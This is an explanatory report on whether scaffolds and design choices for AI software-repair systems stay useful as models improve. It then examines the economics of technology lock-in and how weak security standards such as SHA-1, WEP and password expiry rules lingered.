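The 45% figure is much less certain than it looks. The 0.040 in the formula has a 95% confidence interval of −0.074 to 0.155, which includes zero, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. Kim and colleagues used the threshold to predict whether teams would help in 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and 15 of the predictions were correct, but each combination had only 20 tasks. They call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design and don't claim it is a universal law.

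*PACE* (2026), another study of multi-agent systems, lists further reasons for caution. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so improvements look smaller near the top of the scale. High and low single-agent scores also tend to come from different benchmarks and model families, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of capability. And if a team of agents uses more compute than the single agent, its advantage may come from the extra compute.

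*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a preregistered study, applied the rule to customer service, with another model playing the customer. Across about 7,950 conversations, the team scored on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. The test was somewhat unfair to the team, because its planner never saw descriptions of the tools another agent was using. Yang and Shi could not determine whether the team's disadvantage grew as the models got stronger. In their setting, the team did not help the weaker models either, so there was no benefit for a stronger model to remove.

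### Evidence that scaffolds still matter

If models need scaffolds less as they get stronger, the choice of scaffold should matter least for the strongest models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this prediction in a preregistered experiment with five models and three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold was a loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second had the model write a full plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

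The prediction held on the easier questions among Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and only 3 for Opus 4.7, the most capable. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its scaffold at least as much as the weakest. Opus scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the three-role design. That gain also conflicts with the 45% rule, under which a model that scores 56% alone should gain nothing from a team.

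These figures exclude runs that a fault in Anthropic's service interrupted. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap for Opus on the harder questions fell to 14 points. The simple loop also used different tools from the other two scaffolds. Opus gained about as much from the plan-first scaffold, which used the same tools as the three-role design, so the tools may explain part of the improvement. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, and with it on they might have done some of the planning themselves. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are models of different sizes sold at the same time, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about what happens when one generation replaces another.

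Scaffolds also affect cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task, which largely determines the bill, differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, such as idle loops or running out of turns, which appeared with both models. A hospital that compared services only on the share of flaws repaired could miss most of the difference in cost.

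Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found something similar in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on several benchmarks. The scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the model did. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for the benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal roughly two years of progress. Some of the specialized scaffolds may be tuned too closely to their benchmarks to do as well elsewhere.

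Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, partly because a company can train its models inside its own scaffold and improve the two together. They acknowledge that they have too little data over time to show a trend. They found that changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others on the same benchmark, so it is risky to assume that a scaffold tuned for one model will suit the next.

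A new version of a scaffold is not necessarily better, either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes tests of 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold, Qwen Code, in which the quality of the results fluctuated even though the model stayed the same. Users often blame the model when results get worse, and a hospital could make the same mistake if its vendor updated the model and the scaffold at the same time.

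These findings are compatible with Anthropic's account of the resets, because a good scaffold can remain valuable even when parts of it stop being useful. The most direct test would run an old and a new scaffold with both an old and a new model, but none of these studies included it. Until someone runs that test, the hospital group should expect its vendor to keep revising the scaffold after each change of model.

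### A repair system, part by part

**Task decomposition.** Some evidence suggests that stronger models make fixed procedures for dividing up a repair obsolete. Trail of Bits used separate agents to find the cause of a flaw, choose a strategy, write the repair and learn from failed attempts. The general agents in Team Atlanta's test organized this work without custom instructions, and the best did well. The SWE-bench Verified results also suggest that dividing a software problem among agents no longer helps a capable model much. However, the results on Starace's harder questions suggest that it still helps. Decomposition can also save money when it lets a system use mid-tier models, as Trail of Bits did, so a buyer with a tight budget may want to keep it longer.

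Having agents compete has held up better. Team Atlanta gave one agent a set of repairs that had all passed the automatic checks and asked it to pick the best. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, its choices nearly always beat every individual agent's record and otherwise tied with the best. Three candidates gave the best average result, and adding more did not reliably help. The benefit seems to come from comparing the answers, since in the study by Kim and colleagues, a team whose members worked separately did badly when the system merely joined their answers together.

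**Memory handling.** Context resets are the clearest example of a design that has aged, and custom search tools may be aging too. In the competition's 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta's basic repair agent tried 20 times to fix a flaw in Nginx, a web server, and only 5 of the patches compiled. The agent lacked two definitions stored elsewhere in the code. When the team supplied them, 18 of 20 patches compiled, and the team went on to train custom models to retrieve such code. The agents of 2026 searched the code with their default tools. Nobody has published a comparison with and without the custom retrieval models, so it is unclear how much they would still help.

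Systems still need memory because context windows are limited, but the model can now make more of the decisions about what to keep. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tool results before reading them, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45% to 62%.

Ordinary fuzzing still finds many flaws, but models have started to replace it for some specialized uses. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow more complicated rules. Six of the finalists each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to language models. Two teams had also built directed fuzzing, which steers the search toward a chosen piece of code. On tasks that pointed to a recent code change, directed fuzzing found no flaws that teams without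 it had missed, because a model could read the change and write a suitable input itself.

Team Atlanta's later test can't show whether fuzzing has become more outdated, since every agent started with an input that triggers the bug. A crash that a fuzzer triggers is still evidence that the program fails, whichever model the system uses.

**Build and test environment.** A system has to build and run a program to learn whether a repair works, however strong its model is. Stronger models may, however, replace the code that sets up the environment. Several finalists failed on projects with unusual setups, such as one that shipped its own copy of a fuzzing tool, which overrode the copy the systems had installed. In another case, building Wireshark took most of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta's system allowed for each flaw. One of the system's repair agents could fix the flaw when Zhang and colleagues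 ran that agent separately.

Developers now handle such exceptions with rules written for each case. A stronger model might work out the exceptions itself, making many of these rules unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues note that no finalist had tried this, so whether stronger models make the setup code obsolete remains untested.

**Validation.** Some checks may become less valuable as models make fewer mistakes, but the evidence so far gives no reason to remove them. At the rates in Team Atlanta's test, a hospital that installed 100 repairs from the best configuration with no review beyond automatic checks could expect about 20 to be wrong.

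The reviewers found 145 semantically incorrect patches, affecting 34 of the 63 flaws. Many had the same faults as the 2025 repairs, and the most common fault was an unintended change to the program's normal behavior. Some also reflected poor security judgment. In Wireshark, many agents relied on the length stated in a packet, which an attacker can falsify. In Log4j, a Java logging library, the right repair was to disable a risky lookup feature entirely, but many agents only restricted it to certain protocols.

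As models improve, a hospital will probably need fewer checks that a patch works and more checks that the device still behaves as it should. Tests that developers wrote to catch crashes will miss most of these errors in behavior. Even the expert reviewers disagreed about four of the patches, so no automatic check is likely to settle every case.

A human approval step is different from a check on accuracy. Anthropic recommends that a scaffold ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, such as restarting a patient monitor. A hospital might want a nurse to approve the restart no matter how accurate the model becomes, because the nurse knows whether a patient is using the device.

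Some evidence suggests that records of a system's work keep their value when the model changes, and no study shows that they lose it. Team Atlanta could test its method of choosing among repairs without new manual review because its members had already labeled every candidate. The 2025 competition and the 2026 test also used the same 63 flaws.

Records kept as summaries may omit details that a later model needs, because they include only what the earlier model selected as important. Anthropic's hosted service therefore stores a complete log of events outside the scaffold, where a new scaffold can reread it from any point.

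Test cases can still become less useful if they are made public. GAIA's practice questions are available online with their answers, and Starace warns that some high scores on the easier ones may reflect memorization. A hospital's collection of failed repairs would remain useful as a test for longer if the hospital kept it out of vendors' training data.

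## Why a worse technology can keep its place

The hospital group might keep its early system even after a better one goes on sale. Economists have argued since the 1980s about why buyers sometimes keep the worse product. The main explanation is that a technology can become more valuable as more people use it, so one with an early lead may be more useful to each new buyer than a rival with greater potential. Critics accept that this can happen in theory but doubt that it happens often.

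### Increasing returns

A technology has *increasing returns* if each adoption makes it more valuable to the next user. One reason is learning by using, since early users expose faults that the maker can then fix. Another is compatibility, for which *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of track gauge. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the connecting lines share it. The repair service could benefit in both ways, because each hospital's failed repairs would give the vendor new test cases, and device makers would have more reason to support a service that most hospitals used.

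*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how increasing returns can lead a market to settle on the worse of two technologies. In one example, technology A is better at first, but technology B improves faster with use.

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
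| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first buyer chooses A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. Each purchase makes A slightly better and leaves B unchanged, so every later buyer has even more reason to choose A. Once 100 people have bought A, it is worth 20. B would be worth 34 with the same number of users, and it would be the better choice for any number above 30. The buyers end up with the worse technology even though each of them chooses the option that is better at the time.

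The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this argument, point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that the example depends on what buyers know. Suppose buyers can see the whole table, expect more than 30 adoptions, and benefit from later adoptions as well as earlier ones. Then everyone choosing B is a stable outcome, since nobody could do better by switching to A alone. But everyone choosing A is also stable, because a lone buyer of B would get only 4. So even buyers who know that B has more potential have to trust one another to choose it.

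If buyers benefit only from adoptions before their own, everyone would rather go last, and it is unclear why anybody would buy either technology. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, avoids this problem by assuming that each buyer's old machine wears out at a certain time and has to be replaced. Similarly, a hospital facing attacks can't put off its defense until other hospitals have improved the product.

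Liebowitz and Margolis think ownership often solves both problems. A company that owns B can pay the first buyers to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Suppose B's payoff rises evenly between the rows of the table and nobody has bought A yet. The company must give the first buyer 6 units to match A, the second 5.7, and so on until B has 20 users and its payoff reaches 10 without a subsidy. The total subsidy is 63 units. But if 100 people have already bought A, B has to match a payoff of 20, and the total subsidy rises to about 435 units, spread over 54 buyers.

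A vendor with a better repair service could therefore subsidize customers to enter the market, but this would cost much less before the early system had spread. The vendor would also need to be confident of keeping those customers long enough to recover the subsidy. Nobody owns an open technical standard, such as an old security protocol, so nobody has the same incentive to pay for its replacement.

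### How chance can decide the winner

Buyers in the table are all alike, so the first choice is predictable. Arthur's main model has two types of buyer with different preferences, and each new buyer is equally likely to be either type. In the hospital example, large hospitals with their own engineers might prefer repair service A because it is easy to customize, while small ones might prefer B because it needs little attention.

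Let *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of hospitals that have already chosen A and B. A large hospital gets *a* + *r* × *n*<sub>A</sub> from A and *b* + *r* × *n*<sub>B</sub> from B, where *a* is greater than *b* and *r* is the value each earlier adoption adds. It will choose B only if B's lead, *n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub>, is greater than (*a* − *b*)/*r*. A small hospital decides in the same way with the preferences reversed.

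At first, each type of buyer chooses its favorite service, so the lead moves up or down by one as if by coin toss. Eventually a run of similar buyers puts one service so far ahead that the other type switches to it too. From then on everyone chooses the leader, and its lead keeps growing. Arthur compares the two switching points to barriers that absorb a random walk, because the process cannot leave once it reaches either one.

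Suppose each type of buyer abandons its favorite service when the other is six adoptions ahead. Each service then has a 50% chance of taking the market, and it takes an average of 36 purchases to decide the winner. If the first three buyers happen to be large hospitals, A's chance rises to 75%. If A wins, people might later credit its quality, even though the order of the first few purchases strongly affected the outcome.

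A service that is worse overall can win in the same way. Suppose large hospitals care more about the choice and abandon A only when B leads by six, while small hospitals abandon B when A leads by four. Hospitals as a whole would be better off with A if each adoption is worth the same to both types, but B still takes the market 40% of the time.

The result depends on returns that keep increasing. In Arthur's model, the two technologies share the market about equally if extra users add nothing or make a technology less valuable. Both can also survive if the benefits of adoption level off before either has won. Cotton mills, for example, used two kinds of spinning machine side by side into the 1920s. One worked well with a narrow range of cotton grades, the other was less efficient but could handle a wider range, and mills differed in the cotton they could get. Hospitals with very different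 equipment might support several repair services for a similar reason. Defensive software may also become less valuable as it spreads, because a widely used service attracts more attackers.

Arthur thought the most common kind of lock-in in practice was simpler than any of his models. People adopt a technology for good reasons, conditions change, and by then users and other equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and Britain's railway gauge, which he considered too narrow. An early AI defense could follow this pattern without any bad luck at the start, because AI models improve after it is adopted.

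### Waiting for someone else to move

Users may stay with an old technology even when all of them would prefer a new one. Suppose two hospital groups exchange warnings about attacks through the same early system, which is worth 5 units a month to each. If both moved to a newer system, each would get 8. If only one moved, it would get 2, because it could no longer exchange warnings, and the group left behind would get 4.

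If each group knows these figures and knows that the other does too, one can move first, confident that the other will follow to get 8 instead of 4. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed more generally that with complete information and identical preferences, the benefits of a shared standard cannot trap an industry in an inferior one.

That changes when the groups are unsure of each other. If the first to move thinks the other will follow with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 5 only if *p* is above one half. A group that puts the probability at 40% expects 4.4 from moving, so it stays, and the other may stay for the same reason. Farrell and Saloner call this *excess inertia*. In the example, the two groups could solve the problem by talking to each other, if each believed the other's promises. That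 would be harder if one of them secretly preferred the old system, or if hundreds of hospitals had to agree.

In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner examined a transition that has to be gradual because many people already use the old technology. The first to switch bear most of the temporary incompatibility, so too few may be willing to start. A temporary price cut on the old product can also keep a new one out permanently. The vendor of an early system could therefore block a better technology with the same kind of subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis expect to help it enter.

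But users can also move too readily, which Farrell and Saloner call *excess momentum*, because those who adopt the new technology don't bear the harm to those they leave behind. If the large hospitals all moved to a successor, the early system's vendor might stop maintaining it, and small hospitals that could not afford to switch would have an unsupported defense. So faster replacement is not always better for hospitals as a whole.

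### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes these as inferior to other designs and attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily to power submarines. Light water therefore had a large head start when a market for civilian nuclear power emerged, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready to compete.

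The civilian nuclear industry inherited a reactor design that engineers had developed for submarines, which need a compact reactor, even though power stations on land have plenty of room. Something similar could happen with AI defenses if one large customer, such as a military or a national government, paid to develop a system for its own needs and other organizations then bought it because it was the most mature.

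In addition to the Navy's influence, federal policy directed the development of commercial reactors and gave utilities incentives to invest in them, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). The Atomic Energy Commission accounted for roughly 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10% by the early 1960s, and around 40% of its research went to power reactors. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents. By a highly uncertain estimate, this protection was worth at least as much through 2005 as the commission had spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. These totals cover all nuclear power, so we can't tell from them how much of the support went to light water. Still, government decisions heavily shaped this market, so Arthur's random sequence of private buyers describes it poorly.

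It is also hard to prove that light water was the worse choice. The alternatives never had the same investment or operating experience, so anyone comparing them has to guess how good they would have become. If increasing returns are strong, the losing technology will nearly always look underdeveloped, whether or not it had more potential.

### Chemical pest control

Pest control is closer to computer security, because pests adapt to the defense. Farmers mostly rely on chemical pesticides. The main alternative, *integrated pest management*, combines natural enemies of pests, close monitoring and other methods, and uses chemicals sparingly. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemicals remain dominant despite many claims that integrated management is better.

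By 1996, the disadvantages of heavy spraying were well known. That year, the National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* reported that many major pests had developed resistance to pesticides, that spraying disrupted natural controls, and that pesticides frequently caused pest problems or made them worse. A farmer whose fields have lost the predators that eat pests may then need to spray more, a cycle agricultural researchers call the *pesticide treadmill*. The cycle makes it harder to stop spraying, because a farmer who stops has to get through a period without chemicals before the predators return. Neighbors who keep spraying may prolong that period.

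Commercial incentives also favor chemicals. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* (2000) notes that chemical companies sell most of their products as private goods and promote them heavily. Integrated pest management is more of a public good and has less commercial sponsorship, so the article argues that it needs public support.

This is better evidence than the reactor case in one respect, because pest resistance and the loss of natural predators are harms that researchers can observe. The superiority of integrated management is still only a claim, and it may hold for some crops but not others. The case suggests that users may respond to a defense's declining performance by using more of it. If attackers learned to get around an automated repair service, for example, the hospital group might buy the vendor's additional monitoring product. That could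 be sensible in the short run, but it would make the service harder to leave.

### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The most famous supposed example of lock-in is the standard English typewriter keyboard. Arthur told the usual story in a 1983 paper. Early typewriters often had their keys in alphabetical order, which made the type bars jam. In 1873 Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys so that the bars for most words would come up from different directions, and the Remington factory in New York built about 1,000 machines with his layout. Employers bought the machines, and typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so other manufacturers copied it. Later machines did not have the jamming problem, but they kept his layout.

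*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made this story a standard example in economics. David argued that the industry had standardized too early on the wrong system. August Dvorak's rival layout of 1932 could not spread because few people would learn it while Dvorak machines were scarce, and few firms would buy the machines while few typists knew the layout. David repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on it would recover the cost within ten days of starting. If the claim was true, employers had passed up an obvious gain for half a century.

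In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence that Dvorak's layout was much better. Arthur had cited a report that it was 35% faster, but they found three ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. They concluded that neither layout was clearly better. All three studies still favored Dvorak, so David's supporters can ask why QWERTY survived if it had no advantage. But a gain of a few percent might not cover the cost of retraining every typist, and then it would be reasonable to keep QWERTY.

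More recent work has not settled the matter, partly because it asks different questions. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) used probability theory and computer searches to examine the keyboard's origins, and found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances shaped it. This supports David and Arthur on path dependence but does not show that the keyboard is worse. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in among people trading in laboratory markets. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), on the history blog Jane Takes On History, they found no case in which an inferior product lasted, and concluded that the danger existed mostly in theorists' minds. But people in a laboratory can change products without retraining a workforce or reconnecting medical devices, so the experiment leaves out much of what keeps real users from switching.

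Liebowitz and Margolis use video recorders to show that an early lead is not always enough. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for about two years. Its rival, VHS, arrived in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. The main technical difference was the size of the cassette, though many people later remembered Betamax as the better format. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games.

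Most American households did not yet own a video recorder in 1977, so VHS could win by attracting new buyers, without persuading many Betamax owners to switch. A better AI defense would have the same opportunity if most hospitals had not yet installed one. Replacing an early system that already ran in nearly every hospital would be harder.

The keyboard is a poor guide to how long users would tolerate a growing disadvantage, because Dvorak's layout has been the same since 1932 and whatever advantage it has over QWERTY has stayed roughly constant. The successor to an AI defense, however, would probably keep improving, so a gap too small to justify switching this year might be large enough next year.

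### Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes

Part of this dispute comes from using one term, path dependence, for quite different situations. Liebowitz and Margolis separate it into three degrees:

- **First-degree.** An early choice persists, but users lose nothing by it. If two video formats had been equally good, for example, it would not have mattered which one won.
- **Second-degree.** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. Users may regret it and find it expensive to change. Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient, because no better decision was available with the knowledge people had.
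- **Third-degree.** People knew of a better outcome, or could have known, and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it. The opportunity may have come when they first chose or at some later time.

Only in third-degree path dependence has a market made an error that somebody could have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because anyone who knows of a better technology can usually profit by organizing the change. They also count the cost of organizing it, so if bringing all the users together would cost more than they would gain, no feasible improvement exists and the case is not third-degree. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one can explain almost any lasting inferior technology by saying that the remedy must have cost too much.

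A defense chosen before anyone could know of a better one seems at first to be a clear case of second-degree path dependence. The hospital group's managers make a reasonable choice by picking the best service on offer, but they are unlucky because a year later someone invents a better one that works differently.

That is right about the choice of service, but not necessarily about the contract terms. The managers cannot know how the successor will work, but they have good reason to expect one. Suppose they could have bought the right to export their repair records for a small fee when they signed, but ignored the option. If they later stay with the early system because they can't export those records, that part of the lock-in was avoidable, which makes it third-degree.

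When the successor arrives, the hospitals should stay with what they have if the burden of switching would outweigh the benefit. In that case, the original choice was just unlucky. But if they would all gain by switching together and each is waiting for the others, a known and possibly feasible improvement is going unused. The profit motive may not fix this as reliably for security as for video recorders. When one hospital improves its defenses, some of the benefit goes to patients and to other hospitals on the same network, and a vendor can't charge them for it.

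### How long lock-in lasts

A successor that keeps improving may eventually overcome the early system's advantages. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what determines how long that takes.

Suppose the early system's installed base, meaning the users and equipment already committed to it, is worth 12 units to a hospital that stays. That value comes from trained staff, connections to other software and compatibility with other hospitals. The successor starts out equal in quality to the early system, and its lead then grows by 2 units a month. After *t* months the lead is 2*t*, so the hospital gains by switching once 2*t* exceeds 12, which happens after six months.

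The base may also become more valuable during that time, as staff connect more devices and other hospitals join. If its value grows by 1 unit a month, the hospital switches when 2*t* = 12 + *t*, or after 12 months. In general, the delay is

*V* / (*q* − *g*),

where *V* is the initial value of the base, *q* is the monthly growth of the successor's lead and *g* is the monthly growth of the base's value. If *g* is equal to or greater than *q*, the successor never catches up.

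| Successor's lead grows each month by | Base's value grows each month by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 24 months |
| 2 | 2 or more | No end |
| 4 | 1 | 4 months |

When the two growth rates are close, a small change in either one greatly changes the delay. Raising the base's growth from 1 to 1.5 units a month doubles the delay, from one year to two. The hospital group might therefore gain more by limiting how fast its dependence grows than by reducing the initial cost of switching. Halving *V* only halves the delay, and has no effect if the successor would never catch up.

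A long delay is not always harmful. If the early system's vendor put a stronger model into its product, the successor's lead might grow by only 1 unit a month. If the value of the base stayed constant, the delay would double to 12 months, but the hospital would have a better defense throughout. Hospitals would also keep learning from the early system while they waited.

Some of the delay may be unavoidable. Suppose that, of the initial 12 units, 4 are the cost of retraining staff and reconnecting devices, which every hospital would have to pay. The other 8 come from using the same system as other hospitals, and would carry over if they all moved together. If this shared benefit stayed constant, a coordinated move would be worthwhile after two months, while a hospital acting alone would wait six. Farrell and Saloner would call the four-month difference excess inertia. If the shared benefit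 instead grew by 1 unit a month, a coordinated move would still be worthwhile after two months, but a hospital acting alone would wait 12.

Real improvements arrive less evenly than this. A successor's lead might jump when a new model comes out and then stay the same for months. It might also level off below the value of the installed base, and the early system would then survive even though its users knew of a better one.

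## How security standards outlive their designs

Hospitals can share warnings and tools only if their systems follow a common *standard*, a published specification that lets products from different makers work together. Computer security has relied on standards for decades, and some weak designs have stayed in use for ten years or more after experts published their faults.

### How a standard holds a design in place

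Two devices can communicate securely only if they support a common method. A hospital server that exchanges data with an old infusion pump must therefore support a method the pump can use. The hospital might update the server in an afternoon, but it can't turn off the old method until it has replaced or isolated every pump that relies on it.

Certification can also preserve a design. Auditors and test laboratories check products against written requirements, which often name a particular algorithm or practice, so a hospital that follows outdated advice can still pass its audit. A manufacturer that adopts a better method before the requirements change may have to pay for new tests, and may fail them.

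Firewalls and other equipment between two computers are another obstacle, because their makers often program them for the traffic they have seen rather than for everything the standard allows. Bortzmeyer (2022), in *RFC 9170*, explains that when somebody first uses a permitted feature, badly written programs crash, especially in this intermediate equipment. Engineers call this problem *ossification*. The people at either end often can't fix it, because another organization owns the faulty device.

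### SHA-1, WEP and password rules

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 1995. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and the company that issues a certificate signs the certificate's fingerprint. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint, known as a *collision*, a signature on the harmless file will also be valid for the harmful one.

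SHA-1 fingerprints are 160 bits long, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. NIST had published SHA-2, a stronger family of hash functions, in 2002, but certificate companies kept issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites until the end of 2015, and the main browsers began rejecting them only in early 2017. That February, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first actual collision.

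Old devices caused much of the delay. In December 2015, Facebook estimated that 3% to 7% of browsers in use could not handle SHA-2 certificates, and argued that a strict cutoff would deny secure connections to their users, many of them in poorer countries. Two months later, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let the payment company Worldpay obtain new SHA-1 certificates because some of Worldpay's card terminals could not accept anything else. NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

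WEP, the encryption method in the original Wi-Fi standard of 1997, combined a secret key with a 24-bit number that was supposed to differ for each packet of data. Only about 16.8 million such numbers exist, so a busy network would start repeating them within about five hours, and repetition helps an eavesdropper decode the traffic. In August 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a worse flaw that let an attacker recover the key.

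The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that certifies products, introduced WPA as a stopgap in 2003. Its designers made it weak enough to run on most existing equipment after a software update. A stronger replacement, WPA2, followed in 2004, and the Alliance required it in newly certified products from March 2006. But old equipment stayed in use. In 2005, intruders entered the network of the US retailer TJX, apparently through store Wi-Fi that still used WEP, and eventually stole the details of at least 45.7 million payment cards. The card industry did not ban WEP from networks that handle card data until after June 2010.

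**Password rules** standardize behavior instead of software. NIST's 2004 guidelines rated a password as stronger if it had to contain capital letters and symbols. The guidelines also limited an attacker's chance of guessing a password over its lifetime, and organizations could meet that limit more easily by making passwords expire. Bill Burr, who wrote the advice, later told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of it and had lacked data on real passwords.

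Data on real passwords became available when criminals leaked millions of them. In 2010, Matt Weir and colleagues used leaked passwords to show that NIST's strength estimates did not predict how easily attackers could guess them. The same year, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied more than 7,700 old university accounts and found that people changed expired passwords in predictable ways. Anyone who knew an earlier password could work out at least 41% of its successors within seconds. NIST's guidelines advised against composition and expiry rules in 2017 and prohibited them in 2025. But version 4.0 of the card industry's security standard, published in 2022, still calls for a change every 90 days in some cases where a password is the only safeguard.

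| Design | Weakness published | Replacement available | End of permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 in web certificates | 2005 | 2002 | Early 2017 in the main browsers |
| WEP | 2001 | 2003 and 2004 | Mid-2010 on card payment networks |
| Password composition and expiry rules | 2010 | 2017 | 2025 under NIST's guidelines |

The intervals from weakness to end of use are about 12, 9 and 15 years, but the last column gives the dates of bans, and some use continued after them.

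SHA-1 took so long to retire partly because its weakness stayed theoretical for 12 years, so replacing it never seemed urgent in any particular year. Once a few browser makers agreed on a date, the rest of the industry had to follow, because a certificate that browsers reject is useless. Certificates also expire, so the old ones gradually disappeared without anyone having to find them.

Attackers had free tools for breaking WEP almost at once, which made the danger obvious. WEP was still hard to retire because nobody could remotely replace the routers and scanners in thousands of shops. WPA helped because it worked on existing hardware. The card companies could then force the remaining shops to change, because a shop that breaks their rules may have to pay penalties.

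Password rules lasted even though they should have been the easiest to replace, since an organization can change its own settings without buying anything or waiting for anyone else. When an account is stolen, people seldom learn that an expiry rule contributed to the theft, but an auditor will immediately notice if the rule is missing. Managers therefore risked blame if they dropped the rule, while most of the burden of keeping it fell on their staff.

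Rules for early AI defenses could last for a similar reason. Suppose an insurer required two engineers to read every AI-written software repair before a hospital installed it. That might make sense while a fifth of the repairs that pass automatic checks are wrong. If the error rate later fell to one in 10,000, the hospital might still need two engineers to satisfy the insurer, even though no software depended on their review.

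### How TLS 1.3 got through old equipment

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most web connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published version 1.3 in August 2018, ten years after version 1.2. The new version was faster and dropped many weak options, but its designers spent much of its later development getting old equipment to accept it.

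A TLS connection begins with a *handshake*, in which the browser and server agree on a version and encryption methods. Under the older rules, the browser announced the highest version it supported, and a server that supported only a lower version was supposed to reply with that version. Many servers instead ended the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. The designers solved this by having TLS 1.3 browsers always announce version 1.2 in the original field and list the versions they actually support in an *extension*, an optional part of the message that older servers could already ignore.

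Equipment between the browser and the server caused a different problem, because some of it inspected the handshake and blocked anything that did not look like TLS 1.2. When Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in February 2017, many school Chromebooks lost their internet connection because their schools' web filters could not handle the new version. Google turned the feature off again.

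The designers then made the new handshake look like an older one in which a browser resumes an earlier session. The browser sends a session number that has no function, and the server repeats it. Both sides can also send a message that used to announce the start of encryption, though the recipient now ignores it. In browser makers' tests, these changes brought the failure rate close to that of TLS 1.2.

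The workaround let people use much better encryption without waiting for every school and company to replace its filters. But every TLS 1.3 connection now has a false version number, and future designers will have to keep it as long as old equipment checks for it. The successor to an AI defense might need a similar disguise if hospitals' firewalls accepted only messages that looked like the early system's.

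### Keeping unused options working

David Benjamin, an engineer at Google, devised a way to find intolerant software before it spreads. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves a set of values that will never have a meaning. A browser using GREASE picks some of them at random and includes them in its handshake, among the real encryption methods and extensions.

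A correctly written server ignores values it doesn't recognize and chooses from the rest, while a faulty one ends the connection. With GREASE, the faulty server's developer discovers the mistake on first testing it with a popular browser. Without GREASE, the mistake could go unnoticed for years, until somebody introduced a real new value and found that thousands of servers rejected it. Benjamin's *Applying GREASE to TLS Extensibility* (2019), an earlier draft, compares the problem to a joint that rusts when nobody moves it.

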